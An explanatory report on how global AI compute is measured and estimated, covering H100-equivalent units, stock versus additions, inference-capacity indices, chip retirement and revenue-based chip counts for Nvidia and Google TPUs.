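# Annual Public Statistics on Global AI Compute: Measurement, Data Sources and Forecast Accuracy

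## What global AI compute is and what is known about its size

Global AI compute is the combined computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. No government or international body publishes a figure for it. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which infers them mostly from chipmakers' revenue, prices and disclosures. Epoch estimates that by mid-2026 the world's AI chips had roughly the computing power of 31 million Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024), and that this total had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Both estimates depend on what is counted.

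### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the computation needed to build or use one is multiplication and addition. AI chips do huge numbers of these calculations in parallel. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for computer games. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job.

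Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is how many it can do each second. Training means building a model from data, and models have tended to improve as developers used more data and computation. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates of 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 9,000 times as much.

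An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 300 years to do as many operations as GPT-4's training took, and 10,000 of them would need about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because no chip sustains its peak speed and some of the work needs more precise numbers, which the chip processes more slowly.

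Inference, running the finished model for users, takes far less arithmetic each time than training but continues for as long as the model is in use. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, plus more to relate the token to the text before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this kind of accounting to 3.4 million GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Those chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from one large open model. The low figure applies to requests that include very long documents.

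So the number and speed of chips limit how large a model a company can train and how much the public can use it. The limit is loose, because chips don't reach their peak speeds in practice. When the same researchers compared their arithmetic with measured runs, they had to assume that the chips reached 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak speed at moving data to and from memory.

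### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is a poor measure of total computing power. Counts are therefore usually converted to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPU v7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is much slower than the H100. Epoch AI estimates that 139,000 H20s were sold in the first quarter of 2024, which equals about 21,000 H100e.

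The H100e measures speed on paper, and a different yardstick can change the result a good deal.

### Sold, delivered, installed, in use

A chip passes through several companies between manufacture and use, and a total can include chips from any stage onward. Nvidia may book the revenue while the chip is still with the company that builds it into a server. The cloud company then takes delivery of the servers, installs them and connects them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut the time to weeks.

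Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached the buyer and are ready to install, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. Including idle chips can raise the total substantially because so much of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to start work, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, the amount shipped by the end of September. If they take two quarters, the figure is 12 million, 40% below the total sold. Nobody measures this delay systematically.

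There is even less evidence on how much of the time installed chips sit idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the workloads of China's AI industry and concludes that they need an installed base of at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumes that 20% of the country's chips are working at any given moment, which gives a national total of 2.8 million H100e. The 20% comes from conversations and other people's guesses, with a range of 10% to 30%. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. A colleague's tally of chip supplies came to 2.7 million, which gives some support to the middle figure, though the author acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

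Chips also wear out or become uneconomic, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. This has little effect so far. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a chip's likely life as three to six years, and the institute's quarterly table lists about 1.6 million H100e of sales for 2022 and 2023 combined. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would be about 8% lower. Retirements will have a larger effect if sales level off.

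### Stock, additions and doubling times

The stock is all the AI compute that exists on a given date. Additions are the compute that sellers deliver during a period, such as a quarter or a year. People often use "the growth of AI compute" for the growth of either one, but the two can grow at different rates.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* months it has grown by *g* to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

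doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is always 8.32. For growth of 3.3 times a year, ln *g* is 1.19 and the doubling time is 7.0 months. For 2.5 times a year, ln *g* is 0.92 and the doubling time is 9.1 months.

Suppose an industry sells one unit of compute in its first year and multiplies its sales by 2.5 every year after that.

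| Year | Additions | Growth in additions | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5× | 3.5 | 3.5× |
| 3 | 6.25 | 2.5× | 9.75 | 2.8× |
| 4 | 15.6 | 2.5× | 25.4 | 2.6× |

Sales grow 2.5 times every year, but the annual growth of the stock falls from 3.5 times towards 2.5 times because the early stock is small compared with the next year's sales. After *n* years, the stock grows over the following year by a factor of *g* + (*g* − 1)/(*gⁿ* − 1), where *g* is the annual growth factor of sales. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* rises. An analyst who saw only the last column might wrongly report that the industry had slowed.

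The stock can also keep growing when sales do not. If sales stayed at 15.6 in the fifth year, the stock would still rise from 25.4 to 41, or 1.6 times. A halt in the growth of chip production would therefore show up immediately in additions but only gradually in the stock.

The real figures have followed the pattern in the table. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates gives a stock of about 0.3 million H100e at the end of 2022, 1.6 million a year later and 6.9 million at the end of 2024. The stock grew about 5.6-fold in 2023 and 4.4-fold in 2024. It roughly tripled in 2025, and additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024.

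Two published growth rates for AI computing capacity differ because they cover different years. Epoch AI has said that the world's available capacity grew 3.3 times a year from 2022, doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (October 2026), puts the rate at 2.5 times a year. The wording of the older claim suggests total capacity, but Epoch AI fitted its trend line to quarterly sales, so both rates describe additions. The older rate includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT, while the newer one starts in 2024.

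The older rate is also less reliable because Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so part of the measured rise from 2023 to 2024 comes from wider coverage. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal, reasoning that these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in the January 2026 version of its table, they account for about 25% of the compute sold in that period. The 2.5 figure avoids this problem and is the better guide to the present. Additions may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

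### The latest total

The first headline figure came on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), enough chips to draw over 10 gigawatts before counting the rest of the data centre. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gave 17.1 million, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. In May, Epoch AI gave a figure of about 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

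New sales explain only part of this rise, because Epoch AI also revised its older estimates. According to its *Changelog*, it raised its estimate of the compute of Google's TPUs by 36% in January 2026, and in March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. A Trainium2 counts for about two-thirds of an H100, so the cut removed about 0.7 million H100e.

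The most recent evidence is Jason Li's estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), that the peak 8-bit computing power of the world's AI chips had grown 2.6 times in a year. The 4.6 in the title is the growth in a different measure, which reflects how well chips serve long AI tasks. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and specifies that the comparison covers all chips sold to date. Sellers had shipped about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025, so multiplying by 2.6 gives about 31 million by the middle of 2026. This is an inference, not a published total, and rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 29 to 33 million. The underlying estimates are less certain still, as most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for particular chips extend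 by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Even this figure was out of date by December 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter. If the stock kept growing at its recent pace, it passed 40 million H100e during the autumn.

Because compute is growing so fast, a total needs a date, a unit and a stage of deployment, and press accounts often omit some of them. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cited Epoch AI in reporting that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and said the number would double roughly every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Twenty million is also Epoch AI's total, in H100e, for compute sold by the end of 2025. If that total doubled every nine months, it would reach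 320 million by the end of 2028. The article's 200 million fits that growth rate only if the count was 20 million in the middle of 2026. That could be right for chips in operation, if installation takes two quarters, but readers can't tell whether the reporters meant that.

The size of global AI compute cannot be determined from national statistics. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found in 2023 that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute.

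Four questions need answers before the present estimates can become a regular public statistic. What should it count, in which unit and at which stage of a chip's life? Which data could it use? How accurate were past projections of AI compute? What could governments do with the statistic?

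## How the choice of unit changes the result

Estimators calculate every total of AI compute by multiplying the number of chips of each type by a weight, which expresses how much one such chip counts for, and adding the results. The counts come from company accounts and other evidence. The weights depend on the unit, so the same counts can give very different growth rates in different units. For example, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined peak 8-bit speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their modelled capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

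### The H100e calculation

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Google rates its TPU v7 at about 4,614 trillion, so each one counts as about 2.33 H100e.

The peak speeds are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip does every multiplication. Chipmakers also advertise speeds for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. For Nvidia's chips the sparse figure is often twice the dense one, so an analyst who mixed the two would get some weights wrong by a factor of two.

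Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference, and the major AI companies also train with them. The number of bits rarely affects comparisons between chips, because halving it usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips are an exception. The GB200 (Blackwell) and the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) both do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each counts as about 2.5 H100e. But the GB200 does 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, while the GB300 does 15,000 trillion. Developers do run models in 4-bit formats, and a GB300 is 50% faster at that work than expected from its H100e figure.

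### Memory, links and software

A chip runs a model in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens in the user's text in parallel and stores intermediate results in a cache. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's parameters and the cache from memory. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, while decoding speed depends mostly on how fast it can read from memory.

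In its May 2026 model of inference, Epoch AI calculated how memory speed and arithmetic speed interact for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so it reads all the parameters in about 0.87 milliseconds. Each read serves every user whose request the rack is handling at that moment. If *B* users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.5*B* milliseconds. Memory speed therefore limits the rack when it serves fewer than about 870 users, and arithmetic speed limits it when it serves more.

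Operators can't always serve enough users at once to reach that point, because serving more users slows each user's answer. Erdil (2025) modelled this trade-off in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, using limits on arithmetic, memory, network links and delays. Each model has a curve relating cost per token to speed, so no single number of tokens per second describes a chip.

Nvidia's H200 and H100 each count as one H100e because they have the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, it has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second to the H100's 3.35. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that in the best case this gives the H200 1.9 times the H100's throughput on one of Meta's Llama models.

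Links between chips matter most for models too large for one server. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. A server of eight B200s has 1,440, which leaves almost no room for users' caches, so the operator must spread the model over several servers with slower connections between them. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, when every user received 72 tokens a second, each GB300 in a 72-chip rack produced 19,064 tokens a second, 4.7 times the 4,015 produced by each B200. The two Blackwell chips' peak 8-bit speeds are only about 10% apart.

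Hardware explains only part of the gap. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) reported in *AgentX* that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, until recently could not combine two speed-up techniques that the B200 needed for Kimi K3. On MiniMax M3, a much smaller model, servers of B200s and B300s (the server version of Blackwell Ultra) delivered more throughput per dollar than the 72-chip racks.

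Better software can also speed up a chip long after its sale. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports on the latest round of an industry benchmark that times standard training jobs. On unchanged hardware, AMD had raised its speed by about 20% and Nvidia by 20% to 85%, depending on the model. These gains don't change the stock of compute measured in H100e.

### The Inference Performance Index

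In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed the Inference Performance Index, a unit that accounts for some of what H100e omits. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. The index accounts for arithmetic speed, memory size and speed, the speed of links between chips, and support for low-precision numbers.

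In the modelled workload, each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 already in the cache. A coding agent works in roughly this way, adding a short command or file excerpt at each step to a long history that the chip has already processed. There is little prefill to do, so the capacity to hold and read the cache matters far more than in ordinary chat.

The index therefore gives more weight to the newest systems. A GB300 counts for eight times as much as an H200, though its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. This is partly because it has more memory left for caches after storing a model's parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 78 gigabytes per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and also needs only one copy of the parameters, which leaves 280 gigabytes per chip. The GB300 therefore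 has 3.6 times as much free memory as the H200, with only about twice the total memory.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra made up 50% of the world's peak 8-bit speed in mid-2026 and about 73% of its agentic inference capacity. Blackwell Ultra alone supplied about 47% of that capacity, and Google's TPU v7 about 14%. These shares imply that Blackwell chips had 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit speed as the average of all other chips. Buyers were switching to Blackwell during the year, so agentic capacity grew much faster than peak speed.

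Li put the growth at 4.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The interval reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, but not about the workload, which is a long one. For their benchmark, Quilici and colleagues replayed 393 coding sessions recorded at their own firm. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, half of the requests had fewer than 88,000 input tokens, and only about a tenth had more than 272,000. The index's 262,000 tokens are therefore at the demanding end of real use, where large memories help most. An index with shorter requests would probably have given Blackwell less weight and shown slower growth.

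Epoch AI's May estimate supports this. Epoch AI modelled requests of 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens, with no reuse of earlier text, and estimated that inference capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. The two figures also cover different periods, so the workload may explain only part of the difference.

In the one reported check of the index against a real system, GB300s running Kimi K3 delivered about half the throughput that the index's model predicted. A shortfall of that size matters a great deal for estimating how many agents the world can run, but it would not affect the growth rate if every chip fell short by the same proportion. Older chips may fall short by more, since Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, performed poorly on Kimi K3, partly because engineers had not tuned the software for it. If so, the true growth in capacity to run such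 a model was higher than 4.6.

Epoch AI expects growth in total agentic capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the growth rate of the total tends towards that of the additions. The next hardware upgrade should also bring a smaller gain, multiplying a chip's modelled capacity by about 2.2 as Nvidia moves from the GB300 to the Rubin-generation VR200, compared with eight for the move from the H200 to the GB300.

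### Export rules, electricity and benchmarks

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. If a chip supports several number formats, regulators use the highest score. A GB300 scores 60,000 on 4-bit numbers and 40,000 on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 60,000, or 3.8 times the H100's. Chips with unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic count for more in TPP than in H100e, but neither unit includes memory. The rules of October 2023 set one licensing threshold at 4,800. The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, scores only about 2,400, but its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, so it is much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

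Electric power is easier for outsiders to check, because utilities meter it. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying the number of chips by their thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most electricity a chip is specified to draw continuously. A whole data centre draws about twice the chips' total. Measuring compute in gigawatts understates its growth, because newer chips do more work per watt. In the group of leading AI supercomputers that Epoch AI studied, performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while power doubled.

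Benchmarks measure how systems perform in practice. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds simulated agents until the system misses a speed target. The strictest target for DeepSeek V4 Pro requires 75% of requests to run at 180 tokens a second or faster and 95% to start producing output within three seconds. The firm divides the largest number of agents the system can serve while meeting the target by the power the chips drew during the test.

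At that target, Nvidia reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for the GB300 as for the H200. A GB300 draws about twice as much power, so the gap per chip is up to about 40-fold. Part of the gap comes from tuning. Nvidia submitted the GB300's configuration, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that systems it configures itself may have more room to improve.

| Unit | Value of one GB300, in H200s |
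|---|---|
| Memory speed | 1.7 |
| Electric power (TDP) | 2 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (H100e) | 2.5 |
| Total processing performance | 3.8 |
| Inference Performance Index | 8 |
| Agents served, DeepSeek V4 Pro, strictest target | up to about 40 |

Measured results come closest to what users get, but they would make an unstable basis for an annual series. The performance ratio between two chips depends heavily on the model they run. On the AgentX benchmark, Nvidia puts the GB300's advantage over the H200 per megawatt at up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times for Kimi K3. The ratio also changes with the software, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* provides for retesting systems as new software and model versions appear. A statistical office that used agents per megawatt would have to fix a reference model and a target speed. Whenever it replaced the model, it would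 have to recalculate earlier years, and some old chips might barely run the new model.

### One number or many models

*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues against reducing compute to a single unit. Well-optimised jobs typically use 35% to 50% of a chip's peak speed, and others as little as 10% to 20%. Operators can raise that share without buying faster chips, for example by running prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips.

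The article mainly argues that common units can mislead when applied to new chip designs. GPUs and TPUs keep most of their data in separate memory chips, known as high-bandwidth memory. Groq, a chip company, builds the memory into the processor instead. Its chip would therefore count as zero in a statistic of high-bandwidth memory speed, although it can move 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B200. Other firms make chips whose basic operation does more work than a GPU's, so comparing operations per second is misleading. The article proposes a separate scaling model for each architecture. Each model would track what limits that type of chip, and which innovations remove the limit, at three levels: the chip's design, the process of designing and manufacturing it, and its deployment.

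This argument is strong for forecasts, because a trend line fitted to GPUs is little help in anticipating a different design that needs far less electricity for the same work. It is weaker for a count of existing compute, because unusual designs are still a small part of the total. The five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks account for the large majority of global capacity. In mid-2026 Blackwell and the TPU v7 supplied about 87% of capacity on the Inference Performance Index, and both have the conventional layout.

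Separate models also have no common total, so anyone who wanted to know whether the world's AI compute had doubled would still need weights to add the architectures together. The models would also need details of how companies run their chips, which are rarely published. A total in H100e needs only counts and specifications, and the public can follow it from year to year.

The weights are easy to change if the publisher keeps the counts for each type of chip. Li could apply a new unit to past years because Epoch AI's sales data already had that detail. A publisher could therefore report H100e as the main figure alongside an inference index, and revise or replace the index as workloads change. Separate architecture models could inform forecasts, and they would matter more to the total if chips like Groq's took a large share of sales.

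### Retired chips

Epoch AI gives two reasons for leaving retired chips in its total. First, many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, although experts disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. Second, sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chips had been retired.

The second reason is easy to check. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year for a long time, the cumulative total also grows by *g* each year, so *L* years ago the total was 1/*gᴸ* of today's. That fraction is the share of all computing power sold that is in chips now more than *L* years old. The table shows this share for chip lives of three, four and six years.

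| Annual growth in sales | Retired if chips last 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| 1.2× | 58% | 48% | 33% |

At the growth rate of 2.5 times a year that Juniewicz and You estimated, ignoring retirements overstates the stock by a few per cent, far less than the uncertainty in the sales estimates. At 1.5 times a year, the error would be serious for all but the longest chip lives.

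The slower-growth rows show the stock after many years at that rate, so the error would build up gradually. Suppose sales grew 2.5 times a year, then stopped growing, and every chip lasted exactly four years. Retired chips would make up 4% of the cumulative total after one year of flat sales, 14% after three and 40% after five. In the fifth year, the cumulative total, which ignores retirements, would still rise by 18%, although the number of working chips stayed the same.

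A fixed lifetime is a simplification, because owners retire chips when running them is no longer profitable, and that depends on the workload. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was still competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when it served DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few users at a time, but could not keep up when many users needed the memory at once. An H200 may keep earning money with small models for years after it has stopped being useful for large ones. In H100e, it counts as one until its owner scraps it. On the Inference Performance Index, each H200 already counts for only an eighth of a GB300, so leaving old chips in the total distorts that measure less.

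## Estimates from company accounts

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but those listed on a stock exchange have to publish their revenue. Epoch AI builds most of its AI Chip Sales dataset by dividing a company's revenue from AI chips by an estimated price to estimate how many chips it sold. Revenue is the most reliable input. Most of the error comes from the prices and the mix of chip models, which are based on executives' remarks, press reports and analysts' estimates.

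### How the Nvidia estimate works

Nvidia reports its Data Center revenue every quarter, split into Compute (mostly GPUs and servers) and Networking (cables and switches). Epoch AI uses the Compute figure.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
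| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters (to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Compute revenue includes some software and cloud rental, about $2 billion in 2024, so the researchers treat 95% to 99% of that revenue as hardware.

They then divide each quarter's revenue among the chip models. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives give many details when they present results. Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue in the next quarter. By October 2025, Blackwell Ultra accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell sales. Where Nvidia gives no figures, the researchers simplify by counting the H200 with the H100 and setting sales of the L40, a cheaper data centre chip, to zero.

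The next step is to estimate a price for each model. For a rack of 72 GB200s, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 a chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 a chip. Some of that money goes to Nvidia's Networking business or to other firms that assemble the racks, so Nvidia's Compute revenue per chip must be lower. Epoch AI estimated $33,000 to $42,000 and called the width of that range "somewhat unprincipled".

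| Chip | Price range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,000 |

Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips sold. For example, Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter to 26 January 2025, which at $37,000 per chip is about 297,000 chips.

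Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so the researchers assume that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. The fiscal quarter in the example began on 28 October, so 65 of its 91 days fell in 2024. On that assumption, 71 per cent of the chips, or about 212,000, were sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024. The published estimate for that quarter is 201,000, and the deduction for software and cloud probably explains part of the difference.

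The constant rate describes new products poorly. Blackwell sales were rising steeply that winter, so more than 29% of the chips probably shipped in January. When a chip's sales are rising quickly, the method dates some of them too early, which moves chips between neighbouring quarters but does not change the total.

Another problem is that data for the newest quarter are incomplete. In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table, sales of Blackwell Ultra drop from 541,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to 180,000 in the fourth, because Nvidia's accounts then ran only to 26 October. Anyone who summed the table without reading the notes would see a misleading fall in sales. For a related series on the chips' power draw, Epoch AI filled the gap by extending Nvidia's, Google's and AMD's sales at their average growth rate since the start of 2024, so the latest point in that series is partly a forecast.

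Last, the researchers use simulation to estimate the uncertainty. A program draws a price at random from the range, does the same for the other uncertain inputs, and calculates the count. It repeats this many times and reports the median count, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. For Blackwell Ultra in the third quarter of 2025, the median is 541,000 and the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000. Price accounts for much of that width, since the top of the GB300's price range is 29% above the bottom, compared with 38% for the interval.

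This is one of the narrower intervals in the dataset. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. It once overestimated Amazon's Trainium2 total by about 80%.

### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare test of the method by disclosing that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. The Blackwell figure corresponds to 3 million chips, because each chip contains two pieces of silicon and Huang counted each piece as a GPU.

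| Chips shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million |

The two totals, 7 million and 6.84 million chips, differ by only 2%. But a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so the error in the mix of chips affects the compute estimate more than the error in the total. Nvidia's figures work out to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to about 10.7 million, a gap of 8%.

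The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers used Nvidia's number to set their price assumptions. According to its changelog, Epoch AI found a bug in January 2026 that had fed the Nvidia model higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it raised the estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed. The researchers then raised their price assumptions, which returned the Hopper total almost exactly to its previous value.

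Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 a chip. The model assigns $126 billion to Hopper. Rounding could explain some of the difference, as could L40 sales, which the model counts as Hopper, although the one analyst forecast for 2023 put these at only $2 billion to $3 billion. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, whose other parts raise its revenue per GPU. The model may also assign too little revenue to the A100 and Blackwell.

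The Blackwell gap is harder to dismiss because rounding can't explain it. The 2.54 million chips would be about 5 million pieces of silicon, and Epoch AI reasons that the head of a listed company would round down. If the model credits Hopper with revenue that belongs to Blackwell, correcting the error would close roughly half the gap, since the 300,000 surplus Hoppers are worth about $8 billion, or a little over 200,000 Blackwells.

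Lower prices may explain the rest of the difference. The model's Blackwell chips come to about $100 billion at its middle prices, or $33,000 each across 3 million chips. This is the very bottom of the range for the GB200 and well below the range for the GB300. Cheaper versions of Blackwell, which the model leaves out, would pull the average down. Production costs also suggest lower prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which at Nvidia's usual profit margins suggests a selling price of $25,000 to $32,000. The researchers gave this less weight than reported prices because they did not know Nvidia's margin on that chip.

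The 90% intervals for single quarters of Blackwell sales reach 16% to 18% above the median. Nvidia's figure of 3 million is 18% above the modelled total, so it is at the edge of the interval, or outside it if errors in different quarters partly cancel. The researchers decided not to resolve the difference. The modelled total is about 15% below Nvidia's figure, which is a good result for an outside estimate of a secretive market. The gap also suggests that the Nvidia intervals, the narrowest of any large maker's, are somewhat too narrow.

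### Google's chips in Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so there is no sales revenue from which to estimate their number. But Google buys them through Broadcom, a US company that turns Google's design into a chip a factory can make and orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Google's payments therefore appear in Broadcom's accounts, mixed with other items.

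In fiscal 2024, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, including networking chips, was $12.2 billion. Its executives said that custom AI chips, made for particular customers, accounted for 65% to 70% of that, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for custom chips were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

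In 2025 Broadcom had $20 billion of AI revenue. If custom chips made up 65% of that, they brought in $13 billion. Epoch AI estimated Google's share of this custom-chip revenue in several ways. If Google's spending on TPUs rose in line with its total capital spending, which grew about 75%, it was $12 billion to $13 billion. If Google accounted for 90% of the custom chips, it was about $12 billion. Other analysts' models gave $11 billion to $13 billion.

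Then the researchers need a price, and here they have almost no reports to draw on. So they work upwards from the cost of making a TPU: the processor itself, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins the two, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. Broadcom's margin, the share of the price that it keeps as gross profit, gives the rest:

price = cost of production / (1 − margin)

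At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The researchers allow for margins of 50% to 65%, which put a chip's price at 2 to 2.86 times its cost, a difference of 43%. Their evidence is indirect. In early 2024 Tan said margins on custom chips could match Broadcom's overall margin, then about 75%. Broadcom later indicated that they were lower, the bank UBS put them at 55%, and in 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%.

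Epoch AI's results mostly agree with outside estimates. One semiconductor research firm's prices for three older TPUs were all close to Epoch's. For the TPU v7, the firm estimated $8,000, while Epoch's median was $12,000. Two other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. If $8,000 were right, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

### The mix of models

Dividing Google's spending by one average price would give a passable count of chips but a bad estimate of compute, because the TPU models differ so much in computing power. Adding up the quarterly rows for 2024 in Epoch AI's table shows how much they differ.

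| TPU model, 2024 | Chips | Spending | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e (small, for inference) | 1.45 million | $3.9 billion | 0.29 million |
| v5p (for training) | 0.52 million | $3.1 billion | 0.24 million |
| v6e (successor to the v5e) | 0.21 million | $0.9 billion | 0.20 million |
| Total | 2.19 million | $7.9 billion | 0.73 million |

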